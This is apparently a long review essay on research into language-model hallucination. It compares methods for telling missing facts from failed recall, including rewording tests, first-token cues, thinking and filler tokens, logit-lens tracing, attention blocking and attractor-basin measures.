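If a model gets a weakly known fact right in 4 of 32 samples, its greedy answer will usually be wrong, and there is about a 51% chance (0.875⁵) that five more samples will all be wrong too. WACK would therefore label roughly half of such facts as unknown. It also counts a correct answer as a failure if the wording doesn't match exactly, which makes this mislabeling more likely.

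### Rewording the question

Kim and colleagues start from the opposite end, with a question that the model has already got wrong, and look for any way of asking it that brings out the right answer. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question with the help of AI and combined them with three instructions to answer briefly and five settings for randomness, which makes 450 combinations. Each question then gets one of three labels, where c stands for any version of the question, including the original:

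- *Recoverable:* correct(c) for at least one c.
- *Uncertain:* correct(c) for no c, but unsure(c) for at least one.
- *Persistent:* neither correct(c) nor unsure(c) for any c.

Kim and colleagues call recoverable errors semantic illusions and persistent errors confabulations. The first term comes from a classic psychology experiment. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark.

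This test is useful only if the labels stabilize as paraphrases are added, and they did so fairly quickly. With about ten paraphrases, agreement with the labels from all 30 reached a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between 18% and 24% of persistent errors became recoverable as the researchers added paraphrases, after which further paraphrases made little difference. The labels were also more stable than the answers. Across different randomness settings, Llama gave exactly the same text only 34% of the time, but the label agreed 85% of the time.

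A paraphrase might contain a hint, in which case a correct answer would prove little. To check, Kim and colleagues compared the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer A under the paraphrase V and under the original question Q:

ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

A hint in the paraphrases should make this difference positive, but it was centred near zero for both recoverable and persistent errors, so the paraphrases don't seem to have supplied the answers. Even so, the models rarely produced many of the recoverable facts. For half of the recoverable questions, no more than 17% of the variants got a correct answer in Gemma 3 12B, and no more than 13% in Llama 3.1 8B. WACK would exclude many of these questions or count them as unknown.

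### Inviting the model to say "I don't know"

In a second round, Kim and colleagues added a fourth instruction, telling the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. This greatly changed the labels.

| Label | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 36% | 4% |
| Recoverable | 62% | 64% |
| Uncertain | 2% | 32% |

Nearly all of the change came from persistent errors becoming uncertain ones. The recoverable share barely moved, so the models had not learned anything or found more of the answers. But when an instruction made it acceptable to express doubt, they could do so for most of the questions they got wrong under every wording. This is encouraging for anyone who wants models to decline more often.

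The 4% figure doesn't mean that only 4% of the errors were confabulations, because a single expression of doubt anywhere in the 600 combinations is enough to change the label. The same model still gives a confident false answer to the original question, which doesn't invite it to express doubt. The shares also come from a question set that Kim and colleagues assembled and filtered for the experiment, so they don't show how common each error is in everyday use.

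### Which errors can existing methods correct?

Kim and colleagues next applied 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations to the two models. They gave the methods only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels. For each method, they then calculated the share of flagged errors that it also corrected.

The seven methods that rely on an estimate of the model's uncertainty corrected, on average, 29.5% of the recoverable errors they flagged but only 3.9% of the persistent ones. Inviting the model to say "I don't know" made little difference, and the rates were 30.4% and 2.2%. Methods that draw on external knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors. Those that adjust the model's computation as it answers, or check the answer afterwards, corrected almost none.

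The test may partly guarantee this result, since errors that resist rewording will tend to resist other small changes too. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears for methods that don't use rewording. That answers only part of the concern, because a recoverable error is by definition one where the model can reach the correct answer, so almost any disturbance has a chance of producing it. The external-knowledge methods are more informative. If persistent errors were simply missing facts, supplying information should fix them about as often as it fixes recoverable errors, but it didn't. Kim and colleagues suggest that the methods often fail to supply the particular fact the model lacks. Persistent errors may also involve more obscure facts, which are harder to look up, or learned falsehoods, which a model may repeat even when given the right information.

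Rewording a question is a practical test because it takes little effort. Kim and colleagues recommend trying about ten paraphrases, with greedy decoding, before concluding that a model needs external knowledge. Few researchers do this. Kim and colleagues surveyed 91 papers on hallucination and found that 15% concluded that models needed external knowledge, but most of those had never checked whether a different wording would remove the error.

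### Does repeated failure mean that the fact is missing?

The number of persistent errors is only an upper limit on how many facts the model can't recall. The flattening curve shows that more paraphrases of the same sort would change few labels, but a different kind of question might still get the right answer. More samples may not be enough either. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model knows an answer perfectly, by a measure that uses more than its generated answers, but is so unlikely to generate it that no practical number of retries would reveal it.

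Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II*, avoid this problem by choosing questions whose answers the model can't have stored. Some of their 3,000 questions concern invented people or things, and others concern events after the model's training ended. A third group concerns details that a supplied document leaves out. The fourth concerns real but very obscure facts, which the model probably hasn't stored, though it might have.

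Researchers gave each of 14 models a single score from 0 to 1, combining how often it declined or hedged, how often it avoided unqualified false statements, and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy. Scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although the models were nearly perfect at finding information that a document did contain. So models with similar reading ability can behave very differently when they have no answer to give.

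This design gives much cleaner examples of confabulation than repeated failure does. But it requires the researchers to know in advance that the answer is missing, and they don't know that for the Boardwalk question.

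## Can context, cues or extra thinking bring out facts the model fails to produce?

Researchers may ask a model about the Boardwalk club many times, in many wordings, and never get the answer "Oasis". They can then show it the text from which it probably learned the fact, supply the start of the answer, or let it work through the question in writing first. But this help can give away part of the answer, so the model may guess correctly without having stored the fact. How much such a test proves depends on how well it rules out guessing.

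### Putting the fact back in its context

Calderon and colleagues built a set of 2,150 facts, called WikiProfile, from Wikipedia, because developers are likely to train their models on it. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Each fact comes with ten questions:

- Two questions test whether the model has *encoded* the fact. One shows the start of the Wikipedia article, up to the words "along with bassist", and the model has to continue it. The other shows the same passage but ends by asking for the bassist's name.
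- Four questions test whether the model *knows* the fact without the passage. Two *direct* questions ask for the bassist, and two *reverse* questions ask for the band. One question in each pair stays close to Wikipedia's wording, and the other sounds more like something a person would ask.
- Four multiple-choice questions repeat these with one right answer and three wrong ones.

The model answers each question eight times, and another language model marks the answers. The grade for a question q is

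g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Vague answers and refusals don't count either way. The two definitions are then:

- *Encoded:* g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with the passage.
- *Known:* g(q) > 0.5 for all four open questions without the passage.

Part of any gap between the two comes from the definitions, since one requires a single success and the other requires four.

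Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before their final answer, which Calderon and colleagues call *thinking*. They switched thinking off when testing whether a model had encoded a fact, because the model might otherwise work out a fact it had never stored. They tested knowledge with and without thinking. These tests give five profiles, shown here for four of the 13 models, all of which come from Google or OpenAI.

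| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
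| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 87% of the facts it failed to produce even with thinking.

Figures from Calderon and colleagues suggest that a bigger model both stores more facts and recalls a larger share of them, though the researchers conclude that size doesn't necessarily improve recall. Among encoded facts, the recall failure rate fell from about 90% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 41% in the largest. As a share of all facts, recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, but the smallest model had encoded so little that it had few chances to fail at recall.

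The newest models in the study were Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Stronger ones have come out since, so the shares may be different now. A newer model doesn't always do better, though. GPT-5.2 had encoded 92% of the facts, slightly fewer than GPT-5, and also knew fewer of them.

Models might also have guessed some answers from the passage. To prevent this, Calderon and colleagues had a language model pick only answers that the passage narrowed down to one possibility but that a reader couldn't easily guess. Its instructions gave "South Africa" after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg" as an example of a bad choice. Further checks discarded about two thirds of the candidates. The smallest model had encoded only 14% of the facts by this test, which also suggests that the answers weren't easy to guess. But bigger models guess better as well as know more, and WikiProfile has no comparison passages about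 facts that a model can't have seen, so it doesn't measure how often a strong model guesses correctly.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

The difference between encoding and recall was clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones, a gap of 21 points. In the strongest models, many errors on rare facts look more like corrupted recall than the missing knowledge researchers have usually blamed. Small models, however, did lack many of the rare facts.

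Most models also did worse on reverse questions, a weakness researchers call the *reversal curse*. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. But on the multiple-choice versions, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and have trouble only with producing the answer. A common explanation of the reversal curse is that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn that B is A, but then reverse questions should be harder in any format.

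However, multiple choice is a weaker test. One reverse question is which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and "Friends Again" is one of the four options. A model can rule that option out without using any facts about Paterson. Random guessing would rarely get more than half of the eight attempts right, but a model that eliminates bad options and then guesses consistently might.

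Restricting the comparison to encoded facts could also bias it, because the passage questions ask for the same answer as the direct questions. The pattern remained when the researchers included facts the models hadn't encoded.

Wording had no comparable effect. In 104 statistical comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that followed Wikipedia's wording and more natural ones. Kim and colleagues did correct many errors by rewording the question. Both findings can be true, because a new wording may fix some answers and spoil others while leaving the number of correct answers about the same.

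### Tip-of-the-tongue states

Calderon and colleagues compare these failures with the *tip-of-the-tongue* state, in which people are confident that they know a word but can't produce it. In 1966, the psychologists Roger Brown and David McNeill read out definitions of rare words and asked people for the words. Those in a tip-of-the-tongue state could give the word's first letter or number of syllables more often than expected by chance. In a related effect called *feeling of knowing*, people predict that they will recognise an answer they can't recall. A model that picks the right band from a list but can't name it unaided shows a similar gap between recognition and recall.

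According to the review *The Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon*, producing a word takes at least two steps. A speaker first selects a word with the right meaning and then retrieves its sound. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, the speaker has selected the word but can't retrieve its sound. Hearing the first sound or syllable often resolves this.

Psychologists disagree about why the second step fails. *The Relationship Between the Phonological Processing Network and the Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon* contrasts the *blocking* hypothesis, that similar-sounding words get in the way, with the *transmission deficit* hypothesis, that the connection between meaning and sound is weak. The experiments in *Aging Effects on Phonological and Semantic Priming in the Tip-of-the-Tongue* fit the second hypothesis better, because hearing a related sound helped people retrieve the word but a related meaning did not.

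Barry, Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Mnemonic factors associated with the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, asked 80 adults to name famous faces and places. They linked tip-of-the-tongue states to names that people had learned later in life or retrieved less often. Language models similarly have trouble with rare facts.

Cues can also give away the answer in tests of people. In *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon in older adults with subjective memory complaints*, participants gave the right answer 69–78% of the time after a syllable cue. But the names were Korean and usually had three syllables, so the first and last syllables together supplied more than 60% of the name.

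The comparison with models also leaves out the feeling that something is missing. A hallucinating model, like a confabulating patient, shows no sign of it.

### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) adapted the first-sound cue for language models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. In their test, First-Token Cueing, they begin the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. The token may be a single letter or a whole word, so their main results exclude one-token answers.

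They chose the first token because models are least certain there. A model has to choose among many names before it writes "Bobby", but few continuations are plausible after that. Across 16 models, uncertainty about the first token alone predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.85.

The tests used open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. On three sets of English questions, the cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors, and at least 40% in all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected a similar share of them. It corrected 49% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 47% for one with 70 billion. The cue also made some correct answers wrong, from 4% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama to 37% in the smallest Gemma.

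The cue worked best when the right token already ranked near the top of the model's choices. It fixed 66% of errors where that token ranked second to fifth, but only 30% where it ranked below 1,000th. Accuracy also rose in all seven languages of a multilingual set. The gain was smaller in Russian, probably because the first token there is often a single letter.

To check that any opening wouldn't have the same effect, Sok and colleagues tried several others. These figures include one-token answers.

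| What the response begins with | Change in accuracy | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the correct answer | about +18 points on average | 16 |
| A random token | −23 points on average | 16 |
| A likely but wrong token | −7 to −15 points | 2 |
| "Given the question, my answer is:" | less than 1 point either way | 1 |

So the token has to be correct. But these controls don't show that the model stored the fact, because someone guessing would also be helped by a true hint and misled by a false one. As Sok and colleagues acknowledge, someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris.

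If cueing the model with the answer's first token worked only by giving the answer away, it should help most when only one answer begins with that token. The researchers took questions where none of the model's likely first tokens could begin the correct answer. For comparison, they let the model complete each of its likely tokens and counted a success if any completion was right. The cue beat this method by about 8 points when only one answer in the dataset began with the token, and by 10 to 16 points when between 2 and 20 answers did. This is some evidence that the model isn't simply guessing from the cue. But a question usually shows whether the answer is a city, a person or a date, so a token that 20 answers share may still leave only one plausible candidate.

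A failed cue isn't good evidence that the fact is missing either. Even when the researchers supplied a complete one-word answer, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes kept writing and turned it into a different answer, as when "Cow" became "Cowpox".

### Does the model recognise the right start?

Sok and colleagues' best answer to the objection about hints is a test that swaps cues between paired questions. If the answers are Paris and London, for example, the researchers give the model each question once with "P" and once with "L", so each token is right for one question and wrong for the other. They paired questions whose answers were of the same general type and for which the model had assigned the right and wrong tokens about equal probability. None of the right tokens were on the model's own list of likely candidates.

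Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 74% of questions when cued with the right token and on 78% when cued with the wrong one, so a changed answer shows very little. The researchers instead measured how certain the model was of the words it wrote after each cue. Four models were more certain of those words after the right token on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The effect is real but modest. If a model recognised the right start on some questions and was at chance on the rest, a figure of 65% would mean it recognised the start on about 30% of all the questions. The test therefore supports the claim that models store some of these answers, but it can't reliably label individual errors.

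General knowledge might also account for part of the effect. When asked for a Russian composer, a model may continue "Tch" more confidently than "Bee" because it has stored that Tchaikovsky was Russian, even if it has not stored the answer to the question. The effect shrank only slightly when the researchers matched answers by narrower types, such as cities or countries, but even those types are too broad to rule out this explanation.

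A model that can answer correctly when given the right first character may still be unable to pick out that character itself. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try an answer beginning with each of the 26 letters and 10 digits. At least one of the 36 answers was correct for 64% of questions, but choosing the answer with the highest probability raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. When the model's usual answer began with the wrong character, the right one led to a more certain continuation than the typical alternative 83% of the time, but a more certain one than the model's own wrong start only 40% of the time. Sok and colleagues attribute tip-of-the-tongue states to a weak connection, but this result looks more like blocking, since the right answer is available but the model favours a competing one.

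### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking avoids the problem of hints because the model writes everything itself. When models trained to think did so on WikiProfile, they produced 40–65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but fewer than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones, and cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

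These gains are surprising because the questions need no reasoning. A model either recalls where Oasis first played or it doesn't. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Thinking makes the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right.
- The model infers the answer from other facts. For example, it might recall that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.
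- Thinking helps the model recall a fact that it has stored.

If thinking only made a model's answers more varied, the model would more often be right at least once in repeated attempts, but it wouldn't be right more consistently. Models trained to think improved on both measures, so variety can't be the main explanation for their gains. Variety may be the main explanation for the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and reasoned only because they were prompted to. With reasoning, they were right at least once more often, but right nearly every time less often.

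Inference is harder to rule out as an explanation. Thinking helped the models produce few of the facts they hadn't encoded, as expected if it mainly helps recall. But a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer the answer, as Calderon and colleagues admit. They prefer recall as the simpler explanation for facts that take only one step.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested the effect of thinking in three models where they could switch it on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model answered two sets of 1,000 questions up to 100 times. The main measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often by more as k grew, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on one set.

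A high pass@k doesn't prove that a model stores the fact, because it has many chances to guess correctly in 100 attempts. But the gains from thinking don't seem to come from breaking hard questions into steps. About 90% of the questions in one set needed only one step, and thinking helped with those at least as clearly as with the complex ones.

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether extra computation helps without meaningful reasoning by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model runs its full computation for every token, so even meaningless text gives it more processing before it answers. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, whose questions follow simple templates. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the improvement didn't come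 only from switching to thinking mode. Adding more filler eventually stopped helping, and performance on SimpleQA Verified fell steadily beyond about 2,000 tokens.

Ordinary thinking gave accuracies of 27.9% and 56.9% on the same sets. Filler therefore seems to provide most of the benefit for a single answer, although over many attempts it never fully matched real thinking. This counts somewhat against the idea that models recall simple facts by reasoning towards them, but is consistent with their sometimes needing more computation to reach a stored fact.

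The content of the thinking also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had produced while thinking, removed any statement that directly answered the question, and gave the remaining list to the model with thinking switched off. The model did considerably better with this list than with meaningless text of similar length, and the list recovered most of the improvement from thinking. The researchers call this *factual priming*.

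When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong man without thinking, but correctly named Birendra when it had its own list of the first nine kings. The list turned the question into an easier one about who came after the ninth king. Answering that is close to inference, but the model must still have stored the tenth king's name. The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so some lists may have mentioned the answer in other contexts. The comparison with human memory is loose here, since related meanings didn't help people in the priming experiments.

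*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that models don't do their best reasoning on recall questions by default, and that training can improve it.

Thinking can also introduce errors, because the model may invent facts on the way to an answer. Gekhman and colleagues used another model with web search to check each fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of attempts with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference. The difference was smaller, but remained, when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Even in that comparison, a false fact may be a sign that recall is already going badly rather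 than the cause of the wrong answer.

Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all true would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. However, checking the facts depends on web search, and a system that can search the web could look up the answer instead.

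## Do the two kinds of error arise from different computations?

Retries, cues and extra context all test a model through what it writes, but researchers can also follow a wrong answer through the layers to see where the computation went wrong. Wrong answers fall roughly into two groups. In some, the early layers add little about the subject, and in others, the later layers lose the right answer. The first group could be confabulation and the second corrupted recall, but this division only imperfectly matches whether the fact is stored.

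### Weak information or a wrong choice

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for two points of failure in Llama 2, Pythia and GPT-J, three open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers had the models complete sentences from a collection of about 80,000, such as "The capital city of France is", and counted any wrong next word as an error.

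For each error, the researchers looked at what the MLP in each layer added to the hidden state at the end of the subject's name. Like Geva and colleagues, they turned this into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, a technique known as the *logit lens*. They then sorted the errors by the rank of the correct answer:

- In an *enrichment* error, the correct answer is outside the top 1% of tokens in every layer, so the model seems not to have retrieved it.
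- In an *extraction* error, the correct answer is in the top 1% in at least one layer, but the model picks something else.

When the models completed a sentence correctly, the answer reached the top 1% in the vast majority of cases.

| | Llama 2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Share of errors that are enrichment errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Share of errors that are extraction errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

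Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J makes more enrichment errors because it has less general knowledge. But GPT-J was slightly more accurate than Pythia, which made mostly the other kind of error. The difference in errors may partly reflect how well the logit lens works on each model, since the lens is only approximate, especially in early layers. A top-1% rank is also weak evidence that the model has retrieved the fact. For Llama 2 it means the top 320 tokens, enough to include every country, so the correct country could rank that high just because the subject is a place.

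To test whether these two steps cause the errors, the researchers added random noise to the subject's name and kept the noise that made the model prefer the correct answer to its original wrong one. They then exchanged the output of one component at a time between the original run and the noisy run, and measured the change in

log [P(wrong answer) / P(correct answer)]

Early MLPs had the largest effect on enrichment errors and late attention on extraction errors, which supports the idea that different components cause the two kinds of error. But the noise only has to make the correct answer more probable than one particular wrong answer, which can happen even if the model hasn't stored the fact.

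The subject was more strongly associated with both the correct answer and the wrong one in extraction errors than in enrichment errors. Noise also reversed the model's preference in 55% of attempts for extraction errors, compared with 14% for enrichment errors. Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but the average entropy they report is slightly lower for enrichment errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76), which suggests slightly more certainty.

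Fine-tuning the models to repair both steps corrected more errors than ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons. The training targeted both steps at once, so this result doesn't show whether each kind of error needs its own fix.

### Tracing facts that the model can recall

An extraction error isn't necessarily corrupted recall, because Yu and colleagues didn't require the model to answer the same question correctly in another wording. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B Chat about each fact in several wordings and studied the facts it got right in one wording and wrong in another. For example, the model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but when asked what his professional field was, it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information. That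 reply expresses doubt, so it isn't a hallucination, but about half of the failures in a sample were plainly wrong answers.

Corrupted recall does not seem to be only a failure at the last step. If it were, the correct answer should usually appear in the middle layers before being suppressed. Jiang and colleagues tested this by applying the logit lens at the last position. At the best layer, the correct answer ranked first in 31% of failed attempts on average, compared with 78% of successful ones. In failed attempts, the correct answer sometimes rose around layer 20 of 32, as in successful recall, before later layers suppressed it, but more often it never surfaced.

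So when researchers trace a single attempt, a fact that the model can recall in another wording may look missing.

The two studies also attribute the late failures to different components. Jiang and colleagues found that MLPs in the last layers lowered the probability of the correct answer and raised that of the wrong one, whereas Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to late attention. Both may be right, because Yu and colleagues measured MLPs only at the subject's name and so couldn't have detected their effect at the last position. There may also be no single faulty component. Hochman and colleagues found that models can compute the same fact through different sets of layers, and they suggest that this is why the best place to edit a fact is often not where tracing locates it.

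### Does the answer depend on the subject?

Cheang and colleagues asked a different question, which is whether a wrong answer depends on the subject at all. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about real people, each asking for a father, mother, spouse or date of birth. (Placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago is their illustration, not one of the test questions.)

For each wrong answer, researchers blocked later positions from attending to the person's name, so that information about the person couldn't reach them. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the block. A large change means that the model was using the name, while a small one means that it would have given much the same answer about anyone.

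They measured the change by *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If a token has probability p normally and q with the block, and m is the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ p ln(p / m) + ½ Σ q ln(q / m)

where the sums run over all tokens. Suppose the model gives two names probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the block changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.10. If it changes them only to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.01. Identical probabilities give 0, and the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69.

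The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues called errors above it *associated* and all others *unassociated*. These are the results for LLaMA, with people grouped by how often readers view their Wikipedia pages:

| | All questions | Least-viewed people | Most-viewed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 (28.5%) | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1,406 (11.4%) | 1% | 14% |
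| Unassociated error | 7,381 (60.0%) | 94% | 34% |

Mistral's totals were similar. Cheang and colleagues argue that associated errors may be a substantial share of the errors users see, because users may ask mostly about well-known subjects. But even for the most-viewed people, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones. The ratio depends on the threshold, which is the average for correct answers. This is a high threshold, since many correct answers must fall below it. A lower one would reclassify some unassociated errors as associated.

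*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes a possible cause of associated errors. When two statements share some of their words, the model may ignore the words that distinguish them and complete the rarer statement with the ending of the more common one. If the training data often mentions Obama alongside Chicago, the model might complete a sentence about his birth as if it were about his career. Not every associated error is corrupted recall, though, because a model can have a strong wrong association without storing the right answer.

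### How circular is the evidence?

To trace the answers in more detail, Cheang and colleagues then intervened at each layer. They corrupted the hidden states at the person's name, blocked attention from the name to the last position, or corrupted the hidden state at the last position. All three interventions affected correct answers and associated errors to a similar degree, and affected unassociated errors much less. They conclude that associated errors come from the same process as correct recall.

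The attention result is expected, because Cheang and colleagues labelled the errors by blocking attention. They acknowledge this, and reply that the other two interventions are independent evidence. But corrupting the person's name is only partly independent, because information at the name can reach the answer only through attention. If blocking attention from the name hardly changes an answer, corrupting the name is unlikely to change it much either.

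Measurements that don't involve intervention are more convincing. The *norm*, or size, of the hidden states at the person's name was nearly the same for associated errors as for correct answers, but up to about 5% smaller for unassociated errors in LLaMA's middle layers. Earlier research had linked larger norms to names that appear more often in training, so the smaller norm suggests that the model had learned less about these people. The popularity figures, which come from outside the model, support this.

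The hidden states at the last position also differed. Cheang and colleagues compared them by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for states that point in the same direction and 0 for states at right angles. In early layers, similarity was about 0.9 within all three groups. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors. The wording shared by all the questions seems to dominate the state when the model has little information about the particular person. The model also spread its probability over more names in unassociated errors. These differences help explain why existing detectors catch unassociated errors much more easily, and why models learn more readily to decline those questions.

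Unassociated errors therefore look a lot like confabulation. But being familiar with a person isn't the same as knowing who their father was, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that a model might answer some of these questions correctly if they were reworded.

### Recall as settling into a basin

A more recent paper, *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026), compares recall to a marble rolling into a hollow, where it ends up at the same lowest point wherever it starts on the slopes. Mathematicians call that point an *attractor* and the area that leads to it a *basin*. The paper argues that each fact a model has learned forms a basin in the space of possible hidden states, so different wordings of a question lead to the same attractor.

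On this account, a model can fail in two ways. It may never have learned the fact, so the hidden state has no basin to settle into. This corresponds to confabulation. Or it may have learned the fact, but information in the prompt pulls the hidden state away from the basin. Liang and colleagues call this conflict. It is a narrow form of corrupted recall because it excludes clashes between two stored facts.

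To control exactly what the model had learned, researchers invented 1,600 entities with names such as E000836 and taught Qwen2.5-3B a five-digit code for each. They stored the codes in *adapters*, small sets of extra weights attached to chosen parts of a model. Adapters trained on a single wording produced the right code every time in that wording and almost never in others, so testing with other wordings would usually miss a fact the model had stored. When the training used 53 wordings, the model with adapters in its MLPs recalled every code regardless of wording, but it could no longer read a code supplied in the prompt.

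When the prompt gave a code that differed from the learned one, the model still produced the first digit of the learned code about 77% of the time. By the fifth digit, its accuracy was near chance, but its confidence had not dropped. It also confidently made up codes for entities it had never learned, whereas the original model, without an adapter, declined to answer.

Liang and colleagues used a measure called the *geometric margin* to tell whether a hidden state was in a basin:

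margin(x) = the smallest value of ‖h(x) − mᵢ‖ over all learned entities i

Here h(x) is the final-layer hidden state just before the first digit, and mᵢ is the centre of entity i's basin, estimated by averaging the hidden states from several wordings. A small margin means the state is close to something the model has learned.

| Question | Correct answers | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Learned code, training wording | 100% | 22.0 |
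| Learned code, new wording | 100% | 34.9 |
| Learned code, different code in the prompt | 32% | 102.2 |
| Code never learned | 0% | 133.1 |

The margin perfectly separated learned codes in the training wording from invented ones (AUROC 1). Entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next digit, reached an AUROC of 0.981, but some invented codes had almost no entropy. Catching every invented code by entropy alone would require rejecting 99.5% of the correct answers.

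Conflict was harder to diagnose. The nearest basin was the right one in 96% of these cases, but neither the margin nor similar measures reliably predicted whether the model would give the learned code (AUROCs were below 0.75). The average margin was also closer to the average for unlearned codes than to the average for successful recall. These tests compared right answers with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the margin separates the two kinds of error.

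In 31 of 60 questions about unlearned entities, the hidden state drifted into another entity's basin, so confabulation doesn't always happen outside a basin. But the model wasn't simply recalling that entity's code. When an invented code matched a learned one, it belonged to the nearest entity only about 16% of the time. Liang and colleagues attribute most of the matches to a general bias towards codes the model had practised writing.

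The clean separation depends on varied training. When the MLPs were trained on a single wording, the margin distinguished learned from unlearned entities well with 25 to 100 entities, but with 1,600 its AUROC fell to 0.434, slightly worse than guessing. The model still recalled all the codes in the wording it had learned. Facts can therefore be stored without forming distinct basins, and rare facts that appear in only a few wordings may be stored this way.

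### From invented codes to real questions

Liang and colleagues also tested the margin on facts that Qwen2.5-3B had learned in its ordinary training. They asked the model 196 questions about national capitals, official languages and continents, and it answered 149 correctly. The margin averaged 44.7 for correct answers and 87.5 for wrong ones. Its AUROC was again 1, compared with 0.622 for entropy.

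That result is less impressive than it looks. Nobody knows in advance where the basins for real facts are, so the researchers calculated a centre from each question the model answered correctly, then measured how far each question was from the nearest centre. A correctly answered question will naturally be close to the centre it supplied, an advantage the wrongly answered questions didn't have. The test also doesn't show whether the model had stored any of the 47 answers it got wrong.

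The margin did much worse when the centres came from other kinds of question. With centres based only on capitals, the AUROC was 0.528 for continents and 0.171 for languages, so correct answers about languages were usually farther from a centre than wrong ones. A small network trained on capitals to predict the margin from the hidden state did better, with an AUROC of 0.887 on the other two topics combined. This suggests that hidden states before correct answers share something across topics. But most of the evidence comes from languages, where entropy alone also separated correct answers from wrong ones perfectly. On continents, the network's AUROC was only 0.620.

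*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses the idea of basins differently. The correct and false answers each have a basin, and the random choice of the first token determines which one the model enters. The false basin is more stable, and disturbing a single step pushed the model into it 87.5% of the time. This fits corrupted recall, where a model can produce either answer, better than it fits a missing fact.

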